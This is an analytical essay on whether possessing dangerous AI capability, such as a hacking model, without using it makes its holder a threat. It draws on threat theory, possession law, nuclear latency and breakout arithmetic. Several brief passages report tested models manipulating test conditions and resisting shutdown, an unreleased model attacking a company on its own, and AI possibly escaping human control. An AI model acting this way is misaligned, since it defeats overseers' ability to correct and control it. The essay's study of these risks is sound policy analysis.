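# Whether possessing dangerous AI capability without using it is a security threat

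## What it means to threaten, to be a threat and to feel threatened

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that some fifty organisations would get the model to find and repair flaws in important software, and that the company did not plan to offer it to the general public. Did Anthropic threaten anyone?

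It had demanded nothing and announced no attack, so in one ordinary sense it had not threatened anyone. But it controlled a tool that could do serious damage in the wrong hands, and that may be enough to make it a threat in another sense. People were certainly worried. The Week's *AI arms race*, a digest of press commentary, describes G7 finance ministers meeting bank chiefs to discuss what AI-enabled hacking might do to the banks.

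Strategists have long asked whether someone who holds a nuclear arsenal without using it is a threat to others, and lawyers have asked the same about guns. The AI version concerns a state or company that has a system able to do great harm, or the computing power to build one, and never uses it against anyone. The question matters more if developers keep their strongest models to themselves, which they may do. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reported in November that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally.

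### Three senses of "threat"

To make a threat is to communicate, in words or by conduct, that one will do harm, usually unless the other party meets some condition. A racketeer can tell a shopkeeper "pay, or the shop burns", say simply "your shop is going to burn", or remark on how dry the timber is. Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, calls these threats conditional, categorical and covert respectively, and argues that all three have an underlying conditional structure. According to Schiller, people make threats to change the situation in which the listener has to decide. The racketeer's threat makes paying look better than it did before.

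A person can threaten harm without having the means to carry it out. *Force of Words*, a study of terrorism built on interviews with members of the IRA, distinguishes warnings, hoaxes, pledges and bluffs by whether the violence is immediate or still to come and whether the speaker intends to be truthful. It describes some attacks as consisting only of threats. An empty threat can also be wrong in itself. In *On the Immorality of Threatening*, Anderson compares a credible bluff with a deliberately false warning about some other source of harm. Both speakers lie about a future harm, but Anderson judges the bluff likely to be worse, and wrong in a different way. If Anderson is right, the danger that a threat will be carried out cannot be the only objection to making it.

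To be a threat is to be a source of danger to someone, whether or not anyone has communicated anything. In *Threat Assessment*, written for American police officers dealing with stalkers, workplace killers and people who attack public figures, Fein, Vossekuil and Holden (1995) observed that many people who make threats do not pose one, and that some people who pose a threat never make any. An officer who waits for a spoken threat may therefore neglect better evidence, such as signs that a person has been choosing among targets.

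A perceived threat is the danger that an observer believes another actor poses. The word "security" is ambiguous because its dictionary definition, which *Meaning of Security* takes as a starting point, is the condition of "being or feeling secure". A "security threat" can therefore be something that makes people less safe or something that makes them feel less safe. Perceptions have effects under either meaning. *Building from the Brain* (2024) points out that scholars of international relations often treat threat perception as a cause when they explain wars, crises and coercion.

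Making a threat, being a threat and being perceived as a threat can each occur without the others. A man who falsely tells a cashier that he has a gun makes a threat without having the means to carry it out, and if the cashier doesn't believe him, there is no perceived threat either. A state that has secretly built missiles and plans to fire them at an unsuspecting neighbour is a threat without having made one or being perceived as one. A recluse who has never thought of hurting anyone, but whom the whole street fears, is only a perceived threat.

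The missile example is uncontroversial because the state "means to fire them". When a state has missiles but no plan to fire them, people disagree. Some still call it a threat to its neighbour, while others say it could become one but is not one yet. The definition of being a threat does not settle this dispute, which is over whether an unused weapon with no plan behind it is already a source of danger.

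Imprecise use of the word "threat" obscures the dispute. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear Threats in the Twenty-First Century*, argues that decision makers need a more careful definition of "nuclear threat" to tell serious threats from noise and allusion, and that imprecision helps those who want to manipulate other people's fear. AI gives such people more room. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a think-tank report on AI and global security, notes that AI capabilities are hard for outsiders to observe and verify, so some states and firms overstate what they have while others hide it. It concludes that in a crisis, beliefs about a capability may matter more than how well it works. The alarm over Mythos Preview is a mild example, since it was evident when the size of the danger was much less clear. BBC reporters quoted by The Week wrote that they did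 not yet know enough to say whether the fears were justified or a product of industry hype.

### What "without using it" can mean

In *Bailey v. United States* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide what counts as "using" a firearm in relation to a drug crime. The justices included firing it, striking someone with it, bartering it, displaying it and even referring to it, but not keeping it near the drugs for protection or hiding it close by in readiness for a confrontation. Congress superseded the ruling with a new statute in 1998, but the distinction is still helpful because it separates a weapon that plays an active part in an encounter from one that is merely present.

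With an AI capability, the claim "we have never used it" might mean any of the following:

- The holder has never launched a harmful operation with it. This is "use" in the narrow sense.
- The holder has never displayed it in order to influence others, which is called brandishing.
- The holder has never relied on it in bargaining, even silently, as a negotiator can when the other side already knows what is in the vault.
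- The holder has used it, but only for defence.

A holder can pass one of these tests and fail another. Anthropic launched no attack with Mythos Preview, but it publicly described the model's capabilities in some detail, including a 27-year-old flaw the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Under the *Bailey* reading, merely referring to a gun can count as using it, but only if the reference plays a part in the crime. Anthropic's stated purpose was to get software repaired, so it seems to have displayed the capability without brandishing it. Anthropic's statement that the new capabilities are another reason for the United States and its allies to maintain "a decisive lead in AI technology" is harder to classify. It is an argument about policy and contains no demand, but an official in a rival government could reasonably think that it concerned him.

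"Only for defence" is the least clear of the four. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack. The skill came with general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. A defender also has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it. When Anthropic made its announcement, more than 99% of the flaws its researchers had found were still unpatched, because reporting them to the software's maintainers takes time. Meanwhile, a purely defensive project left the company knowing of thousands of flaws in other people's systems.

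### Weights, compute, capability, intent and propensity

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, which a training program repeatedly adjusts until the model does its tasks well. The weights are stored in files, and whoever copies the files has the model. Some companies publish their models' weights. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that Moonshot, a Chinese company, planned to do so with its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and explains that once such files have spread, the developer is less able to restrict access or monitor use. Developers train and run models on specialised chips in data centres, known as compute, which is expensive and hard to move. A thief who copies the weights of a large model still needs a good deal of compute to run it.

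Capability is what an actor or an AI system could do if it tried. Mythos Preview, for instance, could break into every major operating system when a user directed it to. Developers have some control over capability. Moonshot removed material related to hacking from K3.1 Pro's training. On the company's own test, which nobody has independently verified, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without such measures, so the filtering reduced the skill but left most of it.

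Safeguards block certain requests but leave the model's underlying ability intact. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure with it. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers was to get Mythos 5, a version without some of those safeguards. An outsider who sees the public version refuse a request therefore learns very little about what Anthropic itself could do.

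Intent is what the human holder of a capability means to do with it, now or under stated conditions. Both "we will never attack" and "we will attack if they do" express intent. Propensity is what an AI system tends to do by itself, as distinct from what it is able to do. An owner may mean no harm even though the system tends to break rules in pursuit of a goal. In controlled tests, according to the Federation of American Scientists, models with broad goals have manipulated the conditions of the test or resisted shutdown. Critics reply that many of these tests are artificial and may encourage the behaviour. They accept that the tests show models can act this way under special conditions, but argue that this does not show a propensity to do so unprompted in real use.

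Propensity also complicates the phrase "without using it", because a company can truthfully say it has never used its model against anyone even if the model has attacked someone on its own. Mills attributes a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, to unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### Who might hold what

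States and companies are the obvious holders of dangerous AI capabilities. Private firms build many of the most advanced systems, while governments remain mainly responsible for national security, so the owner of a dangerous capability may be a company without an army. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also finalising a model similar to Anthropic's Mythos for a small set of companies. Criminal and terrorist groups can obtain AI capabilities too, though usually less advanced ones.

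Some analysts would also count the AI system itself as a potential threat. They argue that systems with very different goals may adopt similar intermediate steps, because those steps help with almost any goal, and that some of the steps could harm people and escape human control. The Federation of American Scientists presents this as one contested view among several. If this view is right, "possession" is an awkward word, because the system is both the capability and the thing that has it. A promise of restraint from the human owner would then cover only the owner, not the system.

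The capabilities differ as well. Hacking is the best documented. The evidence on weapons design is more mixed. The Federation of American Scientists judge that AI can speed up parts of the work towards a biological weapon, though laboratory work remains a serious constraint, and that it may not currently enable anyone to build a nuclear one. A third capability is a general lead in AI, which is not a particular weapon. Mills mentions an unreleased version of Claude with which an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old. The proof is harmless, but a rival might well wonder what else such a capable system could do. The fourth capability is concentrated compute, which is needed to build the others. Washington already restricts exports of advanced chips to limit China's access to compute, so it worries about the hardware even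 before anyone has trained a dangerous model on it.

Non-use means something different for a hacking tool than for a general lead in AI. A hacking tool can sit untouched on a server, but a company with a general lead uses it every working day, for research and for building the next model. Someone who says that a lead in AI is harmless as long as its holder does not use it therefore has to explain which uses count.

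### Two simple answers

On one view, having a dangerous capability is enough to make its holder a threat. Plans change, governments fall and thieves copy files, so anyone a weapon could reach has to consider what it can do. Some theories of international relations contain a similar idea. *The Damocles Delusion*, an article on how power affects the perception of threats, quotes Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer for the premise that material power makes states safer. Mearsheimer's reason is that no other state can seriously threaten a hegemon. If safety depends on relative power, a rival's new capability makes a state less safe whatever the rival intends. But this view is too broad, because it counts as threats every strong army and the organisations that received Mythos Preview to repair their own software.

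The opposite answer is that a capability is not a threat unless its holder intends harm. This follows from treating threat as intent multiplied by capability, as security analysts often do, using a formula the Federation of American Scientists calls a heuristic. It fits the common judgment that a surgeon with a scalpel is not a threat. It works poorly when harm can occur without the holder intending it, as when someone steals the weights or the system itself has a dangerous propensity. Outsiders also find it hard to apply, because the best source on what the holder of a secret model intends is usually the holder.

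## What counts as possessing a dangerous AI capability

Both of those answers assume that the holder actually has the capability, which is often hard to establish with AI. Suppose one company owns 200,000 AI chips but has never trained a model that can hack. Another has a model that could break into a power company's network, but nobody has noticed. A hospital group subscribes to someone else's model, and a graduate student has downloaded the weights of a free model to translate poetry. All four have something that could contribute to an attack, but it would be odd to say that they all possess the capability to carry one out.

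### From chips to an attack

A state that wants to shut down a rival's power grid with an AI hacking model needs several things:

- Inputs, meaning chips, data and staff who know how to train large models.
- A trained model that has the harmful ability, even if nobody has yet seen it.
- Someone to draw the ability out and measure it, which developers call elicitation. This can take better instructions, software tools for the model to work with, or some extra training.
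- Control of the weights, so that no outsider can switch the model off or watch what it does.
- Operators, targets and a person with the authority to give the order.

An actor can acquire these items in almost any order. A thief who copies the weights doesn't need the staff who trained the model. A military hacking unit may have had operators, targets and authority for years and lack only the model. Anthropic acquired the second item with Mythos Preview without aiming to. Some missing items also take much longer to supply than others. A large data centre can take years to build, while a minister can give an order within minutes.

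An entry on abilities in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes competence, potentiality and opportunity as meanings of "can". "She can understand French" may mean that she knows the language, that she would understand it if she took classes, or that she can understand it now that she is awake. A company that has chips but no model can hack a power grid only in the second sense, as someone who has never studied French can understand it.

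Sagan (2010) complained of a similar confusion in research on how quickly states could build nuclear weapons. Political scientists often ignored the technical facts of the nuclear fuel cycle, while technical writers often ignored the politics that affect whether a government can build weapons. Judging AI capability by chips alone repeats the technical writers' mistake, because it leaves out operators and orders.

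### Ability, ableness and resources

The political theorist Peter Morriss distinguished "ability" from "ableness". Lukes (2005) explains in *Power* that ability is what someone can do across a range of standard conditions, while ableness is what they can do under the conditions of a specific place and time. A burglar who can pick most locks still has that ability when he faces a bricked-up doorway, but he lacks the ableness to get in.

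The difference between ability and ableness matters constantly for hacking tools. When a software maker fixes a flaw that a model can exploit, the model's owner loses ableness against every customer who installs the fix. The model is unchanged, and next month it may find another flaw. I would therefore tie possession to ability, because otherwise a company could gain and lose possession several times a year without changing its model. I would use ableness as a guide to how worried a potential victim should be this week.

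Pansardi (2012), in *Power to and power over*, pointed out that both terms refer to potential power, and proposed dropping the second, "ableness", because it matched her own definition of power. Morriss replied in *A response to Pamela Pansardi* that she had not shown his distinction to be redundant. Kittle's *On General and Non-General Abilities* separates two meanings of a "general" ability: one that someone can have without an opportunity to use it, and one that covers a wide range of circumstances. A model that can break into only one brand of router has a narrow ability, but its owner still has that ability when no such router is within reach.

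Morriss also warned against equating power with the resources behind it, a mistake he called the vehicle fallacy. Lukes gives the example of the United States, which discovered in Vietnam and postwar Iraq that military superiority is not the same as power. Counting forces and weapons can therefore mislead analysts about which side is more powerful. With AI, they may be tempted to count chips. Lukes also describes an opposite mistake, the exercise fallacy, which is to recognise power only when somebody exercises it. Someone who made that mistake about AI would conclude that a company with an unused hacking model has no hacking capability.

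Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, objected that counting resources is not a fallacy if the count is relational. The power that money gives someone, for example, depends on how much money others have. Likewise, 100,000 chips give a company more power when its nearest rival has 5,000 than when that rival has a million. Dowding's point improves comparisons between stocks of chips, but it doesn't justify inferring that a company has a hacking model because it has many chips. The company with the most chips may be using all of them to generate video.

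### Four tests

Criminal law commonly treats possession as control plus knowledge. A traveller doesn't possess drugs that a stranger slipped into her suitcase without her knowledge. She also doesn't possess drugs she can see in another passenger's bag, because she has no control over them. Control doesn't require physical contact, so a man who keeps a rifle in a storage unit and carries the key possesses the rifle. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, someone who did not knowingly acquire a thing must have been aware of controlling it for long enough to be able to get rid of it.

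An AI capability may not work yet, or may work only occasionally, so it needs two more tests. Readiness is how much more time and effort the holder needs before using it. Reliability is how often it would succeed. Possession means knowingly controlling a capability that is ready, or nearly ready, to use, and reliability determines how valuable that possession is.

Counting "nearly ready" systems requires a limit on how much work may remain. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026), a critique of American AI export policy, proposes counting AI as weaponised only if its harmful effect is immediate or achievable with "trivial modification". A crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to recognise military targets would not count. This test seems about right, although what is trivial depends on who is modifying the system. A developer's engineers might need only an afternoon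 to remove a safeguard that a customer could never remove.

Control can also be partial. Gilabert holds in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* that agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. Full control in this sense means being able both to bring the outcome about and to prevent it, and in several of the hard cases the actor has only one of these abilities.

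| Case | Control | Knowledge | Readiness | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud provider renting out chips | Can stop the customer's work but usually can't direct the model | Often little | Months, if it must train its own model | Unknown until it has a model |
| Person who downloads open weights | Full and irrevocable | Varies | Depends on compute, skill and safeguards | Depends on the model and the user |
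| Customer with revocable access | Partial | Usually some | Immediate for permitted requests | Close to the developer's, except where safeguards interfere |
| Developer of a model with an undiscovered ability | Full control of the weights | None | Unclear | Unmeasured |

A cloud provider can cut off a customer who runs a dangerous model, but this doesn't enable it to use the model itself. It possesses compute, and so at most a latent capability. If it also has a readable copy of the customer's weights and knows what the model can do, it comes closer to possessing the dangerous capability, because only its contract and the law stop it from using the model.

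A person who downloads a model's open weights has better control over it than most customers who pay for access to a hosted model, since nobody can take the files back. But a student who downloads the weights to translate poetry may know nothing about the model's hacking capability, and may not own a computer powerful enough to run it well.

Revocable access is a strong restriction only if the provider can act before the customer finishes a harmful job. If the job takes an afternoon and the provider checks its logs once a week, the provider will cut off the customer too late. A customer who has used the model to compile a list of unrepaired software flaws also keeps the list after the provider closes the account. A customer with revocable access therefore possesses the capability for as long as the provider is unlikely to notice and intervene in time.

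The developer with the undiscovered ability fails the knowledge test. Gilabert's definition excludes what people do when they are not acting as agents, such as displacing water by falling into a pond. A developer that doesn't know its model can design a pathogen can't decide to use that ability. It may still be a threat because of a capability it doesn't possess in this sense, since a thief could find what the developer missed or the system could act by itself.

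This creates a loophole, since a developer could avoid "possession" by never testing its models. Criminal courts often close a similar loophole with the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats deliberately avoiding knowledge as having it. It makes sense to apply the same rule to a developer that has good reason to suspect a dangerous ability and chooses not to test for it.

How much it matters whether a developer knew what its model could do also depends on why someone is asking. *What is Power?* (2023), a set of notes on theories of power, reports Morriss's view that people talk about power in practical contexts, to learn what others could do for them or to them, in moral contexts, to decide whom to blame, and in evaluative contexts, to judge a society. The developer's knowledge matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to blame the developer, but hardly at all to a neighbour with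 the practical concern that thieves will steal the weights.

### Once or reliably

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. In April 2026 a model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a later saved version of the model did so in 6 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to establish that the capability doubled in a month. If both versions had the same true success rate, the newer one would still outperform the older by at least this much about 18% of the time. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The results do show that both versions can sometimes complete the attack.

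Whether a 3 in 10 success rate is good enough depends on the consequences of failure. A criminal who can keep trying unnoticed, against one target or many, has about a 92% chance of at least one success in seven tries if the attempts are independent. If the same obstacle stops the model each time, seven tries are little better than one. A commander who needs to disable one particular network at one particular hour has a 70% chance of failing, and a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

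Small improvements in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing a long attack. Suppose, unrealistically, that all 32 steps were independent and equally hard. A model would then need to succeed at each step 96.3% of the time to complete 30% of attacks, and 98.4% of the time to complete 60%. A model that made slightly fewer errors at every step could therefore go from succeeding occasionally to being reliable enough that a military planner might use it, without any single breakthrough.

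Test results can overstate or understate what a model can do. The Federation of American Scientists describes the performance of leading systems as uneven and dependent on context, so success in a simulation may not carry over to a network whose defenders notice and respond. Gupta and Reddie similarly criticize the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a well-known test of hazardous knowledge, because a model can answer detailed questions about the precursors of a chemical weapon without being able to design a workable way to make one. A model may also fail a test because the testers did not find the right way to draw out an ability it has.

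### When a state becomes nuclear-armed

Nuclear latency is the condition of a country that has the technology, infrastructure and experts to develop nuclear weapons quickly but has not done so. Japan is a common example, and people sometimes describe it as a screwdriver's turn from the bomb. A country can become latent through a purely peaceful energy programme, or deliberately, to keep open the option of building a bomb. Analysts call the deliberate kind hedging. Latency may influence how other states treat the country in a dispute, but they can't tell from latency alone what the country intends.

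Iran shows how hard it is to say where latency ends. *The Puzzle of Nuclear Status* (2026) recounts that in February 2010 President Ahmadinejad declared that Iran had become a "nuclear state" because its scientists could enrich uranium to 20%, while stressing that its intentions were peaceful. Levite and Dalton, in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, quote the Iranian official Ali Akbar Salehi, who compared the country's achievements to car parts, saying Iran had made the gearbox and the engine but each served its own purpose. They also quote former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz, who called Iran a "threshold state" that may not have a weapon but could get one soon if it chose to.

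On one view, a state with a "significant quantity" of fissile material, usually several bombs' worth, is a nuclear weapon state in practice, even if it has never tested a bomb or otherwise shown that it has a working one. In *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?*, Hymans (2010) treated the question as a problem of measurement and argued that counting material this way has serious limits. *A Nuanced Approach to Nuclear Weapons Analysis* (2010), a letter in reply, agreed with his conclusion. Those who count fissile material risk committing what Morriss calls the vehicle fallacy, because material is a resource for making a weapon, which someone still has to make.

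In a passage reproduced in Econlib's *One might as well be hanged for a sheep as a lamb* (2013), the political scientist John Mueller also argued that counting countries as nuclear-armed for their ability to produce fissile material greatly underestimates how hard it is to build a bomb. He added that it could encourage proliferation, though perhaps only slightly. A country already counted as nuclear-armed has less to lose by building the weapon. AI developers could face a similar incentive if governments treat every company with a strong coding model as the owner of a cyberweapon, because a company would then gain less by not turning its model into one.

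Legal status and capability have problems as markers too. The main non-proliferation treaty reserves the status of "nuclear weapon state" for countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. As War on the Rocks, a website on security affairs, notes, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea therefore have the weapons without the legal status. Definitions based on capability are hard to verify. *Ceci N'est Pas une Bombe* discusses a 2015 glossary in which the five recognised nuclear powers defined a nuclear weapon partly as an assembly "capable of producing an explosion". An inspector may be unable to tell by looking at a device or measuring it whether it meets that description.

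Leaders have based military threats on these definitions. *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold* (Hymans and Gratias, 2013) examined the red lines that Western leaders had drawn against Iran's programme, including President Obama's, "no Iranian nuclear weapon". A government that draws its line at the finished weapon can tolerate a stockpile of uranium that might lead another government to attack.

Drawing a comparable line for AI would be harder. A nuclear explosion is difficult to hide, but a developer can test a model's hacking skill on its own servers without anyone outside knowing. Judging possession by materials, in this case compute, also works poorly because compute is useful for almost everything a technology company does.

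### A breakout calculation

Breakout time is how long an actor needs to turn a latent capability into a usable one. In 2023 a senior American defence official said Iran would need about 12 days to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. That estimate did not include the time needed to build the bomb.

A similar estimate for AI starts with the number of calculations needed to train a model. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and that a state has 200,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so suppose that training achieves 40% of their maximum speed. Then:

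time = 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days.

All four inputs are estimates. The operation count is the least certain, because nobody knows in advance how much training a particular dangerous ability will require. The chip speed is a round number for modern hardware, and utilisation varies between training runs. At 30% utilisation the answer becomes 96 days, and with half the chips instead it becomes 145 days. The same 200,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, in about two weeks.

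The calculation leaves out collecting data, trial runs, hardware failures and the later training that teaches a model to use tools. It also leaves out elicitation, testing, and the operators, targets and authority needed for an attack. All of these lengthen the real breakout time. But better algorithms could reduce the number of operations, and a state could save most of the work by starting from a model someone else has published.

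If the weights already exist, the 72 days of training aren't needed. An operator can switch a model from repairing flaws to exploiting them by changing its instructions. Even if the owner first had to train away some safeguards, and this took 1% of the original operations, the same chips would finish in about 17 hours. The comparison with nuclear latency is weakest here, because a power reactor isn't a weapon, but the file a company uses for defensive work may be the same one it would use for an attack. A company that controls such a file and knows what it can do would spend most of the remaining breakout time finding targets and deciding to attack.

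### Whether compute is worth counting

Gupta and Reddie think that American policy relies far too much on compute. They use the term "LLM Mirage" for the belief that security risks grow in proportion to the compute used to train large language models. In their view, officials chose compute because they could count it, without first defining the harm they wanted to prevent. This also made the rules easy to give up in favor of other interests. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a broad framework for controlling exports of chips and model weights. Within four months, it announced that it would rescind the framework, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomatic relations.

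Gupta and Reddie's best evidence comes from small military systems. Ukraine's forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's advanced H200 chip. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is used to train models that locate radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. They also point out that Chinese companies trained strong general models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with American export rules. A state could therefore have AI that helps it sink ships while staying below a compute threshold.

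They would instead define weaponisation by intentional use or by "objective immediate capability" to cause harm, gain a decisive advantage in conflict or materially help someone do either. A system that can produce attacks on previously unknown software flaws would count as weaponised regardless of its developer's intent. Independent evaluators would measure such abilities directly and keep updating their tests. This is a better way to judge possession than counting chips, though "weaponisation" is a misleading word for a model that its owner uses only to repair software.

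The best argument for using compute as a measure is that the small systems and the large models pose different problems. A targeting model is useful to someone who already has drones or missiles. Mythos Preview's hacking skill was a by-product of general improvements, which have so far depended heavily on large training runs. Compute may therefore be a poor guide to battlefield tools but a reasonable guide to who could build a powerful general model. It is also visible earlier, because evaluators can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, but they can often find out who is buying chips and building data centres. Gupta and Reddie would still keep compute thresholds for enforcement and revise them as tests show how much hardware a dangerous ability requires.

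I find the reply persuasive for estimating breakout time but much less persuasive for establishing possession. A large stock of chips is evidence of latent capability, but a small stock is weak evidence that its owner has no dangerous model, because the owner may have trained a model more efficiently than expected, or downloaded or stolen one.

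## Capability and intent in threat assessment

Knowing what a rival possesses is not enough to judge how much of a threat it poses. Britain's submarines carry enough nuclear warheads to destroy dozens of American cities, yet hardly anyone in Washington worries about them. North Korea causes far more alarm, even though it has far fewer warheads. Analysts usually attribute the difference to intent, but they disagree about how much weight to give intent when nobody can observe it.

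### Multiplying capability by intent

The American political scientist J. David Singer put the two ideas into a formula in 1958, in an article called *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma*:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

The formula describes what an observer believes, so two governments with different intelligence can reach different scores for the same neighbour, and both can be wrong. The Federation of American Scientists uses a shorter version that omits the words "perceived" and "estimated". This makes it look like a measure of the danger itself, but its inputs are still estimates.

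Multiplying capability by intent makes more sense than adding them. A man who wants to destroy a city but owns only a kitchen knife should score close to zero, and so should a government that has missiles but would never fire them. Adding would give both a middling score.

Suppose one state has 500 nuclear weapons and a 0.1% chance of using them against the observer, while another has five weapons and a 20% chance. Multiplying the number of weapons by the chance of use gives 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 for the first state and 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 for the second. If "using them" means firing all of them, these products are the expected number of weapons fired, and the second state is twice the threat.

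That ranking depends on a very small difference in probability. If the chance of the large arsenal being used were 0.2%, the two states would tie, and at 0.3% the large arsenal would score higher. No intelligence service can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.3% chance. The formula also treats a 0.1% chance of 500 explosions as equivalent to half an explosion, but a government might reasonably worry more about an attack its country could not survive.

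Intent can also change while the weapons stay where they are. If a holder means no harm today, but each year there is a 1% chance that an election, a coup or a new chief executive turns its intent hostile, the chance of this happening at least once in ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. This is not the chance of an attack, because a hostile holder may still have reasons to hold back. But an analyst who scores intent as zero because the holder is friendly today will get a threat of zero, even though the holder may still have the weapon if its intent changes.

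How much this matters for AI depends on how long a capability stays dangerous. A state can keep a warhead in service for decades, but a hacking model that outclasses the world's defenders this year may be unremarkable in two years. Over two years, the same 1% annual risk adds up to only about 2%. A general lead in AI is more worrying because a company could prolong it with each new model.

### The security agencies' formula

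American security agencies often use a longer product, which the Federation of American Scientists trace to the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence services:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Here, threat means hostile actors and what they can do, vulnerability means weaknesses in the target, and consequence means the harm that follows. Analysts who quantify risk treat threat as the probability of an attack and vulnerability as the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs. If a hospital has a 10% chance of a cyberattack this year, half of such attacks succeed, and a successful attack costs $20 million, the expected loss for the year is $1 million.

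The longer formula shows that defenders can reduce a risk in more than one way. The Federation's example is polio, where vaccination greatly reduced people's vulnerability without eliminating the virus. Similarly, a hospital that repairs its software lowers the risk from a hacking model without changing the model or its owner.

The formula has serious problems as a method of calculation. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that methods based on it can misdirect money meant to protect American infrastructure. One reason is that the terms often depend on each other. Suppose an observer thinks a neighbour is equally likely to have ten missiles or none, and puts the average chance of hostile use at 10%. Multiplying the averages gives an expected 0.5 missiles fired (5 × 0.1). But if only a hostile neighbour would have built missiles, the ten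 missiles come with a 20% chance of use, and the expected number fired is 1.0, twice the calculated figure. If only a peaceful neighbour would have built them, to deter others, the expected number is zero.

Unlike earthquakes, attackers also respond to what defenders do. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine a terrorist who reads the defender's ranking of likely attacks and avoids the ones at the top because the defender may be ready for them, which makes the ranking wrong. A terrorist who knows less might instead copy the ranking and attempt whatever the defender's experts think most likely to succeed. A random ranking would then have predicted his choice just as well, because he would have copied that too.

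In the main example, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can spend the whole budget against one plan, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or split the budget and cut either plan's death toll to 200,000. B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, so a conventional analyst would recommend defending only against B.

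Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case he uses it. Otherwise he falls back on A. Defending only against B now saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. Brown and Cox add that concentrating on B would still be right if the attacker could learn little from his research. The defender therefore needs an estimate of what the attacker can learn, which the formula does not include.

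This objection is particularly relevant to AI because a model that finds software flaws is the kind of research tool the attacker in the example would want. It can raise the probability of an attack by showing a criminal which targets are open to attack, even if he is no more malicious than he was last year. It can also make an attack more likely to succeed and more damaging. An analyst who counts the model only under "threat" will therefore understate its effect.

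According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox and his colleagues preferred models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one. This is a clear improvement when the attacker's aims are known. It helps less when a company or state holds a dangerous AI model but has shown no sign of wanting to attack anyone, because the defender doesn't know of any aims on which to base a prediction.

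### The case for judging by capability

In January 1907 Eyre Crowe, an official at the British Foreign Office, wrote a memorandum about Germany, which was building a large navy. He considered two explanations of its conduct. Germany might be seeking supremacy in Europe and at sea, or it might have no such plan and be expanding its trade and influence as opportunities arose. Crowe thought Britain didn't have to decide between them, because an unplanned expansion could turn into a planned one at any stage, and a dominant position would be just as dangerous to Germany's neighbours if Germany reached it without meaning to.

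Crowe's second Germany resembles what the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), calls an opportunistic state. Such a state would like more power but doesn't pursue it when the likely losses look heavy. Its intent depends on its capability, because a stronger navy reduces the losses it can expect from acting. An observer who looked only at its present plans would find nothing alarming until the navy was finished.

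John Mearsheimer generalized the argument in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). States cannot inspect the intentions of other states' leaders, and even if they judge today's leaders correctly, they learn little about future ones. A state that wrongly trusts a stronger neighbour may not be able to recover. Mearsheimer concluded that great powers should assume the worst about each other's intentions and focus on each other's capabilities.

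The argument depends on capability being easier to see than intent. This was true in the case Crowe wrote about, since a battleship takes years to build and sits in a harbour. It is less true of an unreleased AI model, whose abilities outsiders may know only from the developer's announcement. A foreign government would have to guess at the developer's capability as well as its intent, perhaps from the number of chips the company owns.

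Judging threats by capability alone would also lead Canada to regard the United States as its gravest threat. Crowe did not recommend opposing everything that made Germany stronger, and he drew heavily on Germany's past diplomatic behaviour. Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as the Foreign Office's senior official, replied that Crowe had judged that behaviour too harshly. He added that foreigners who applied the same method to the British Empire might find it alarming.

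### The case for asking about intent

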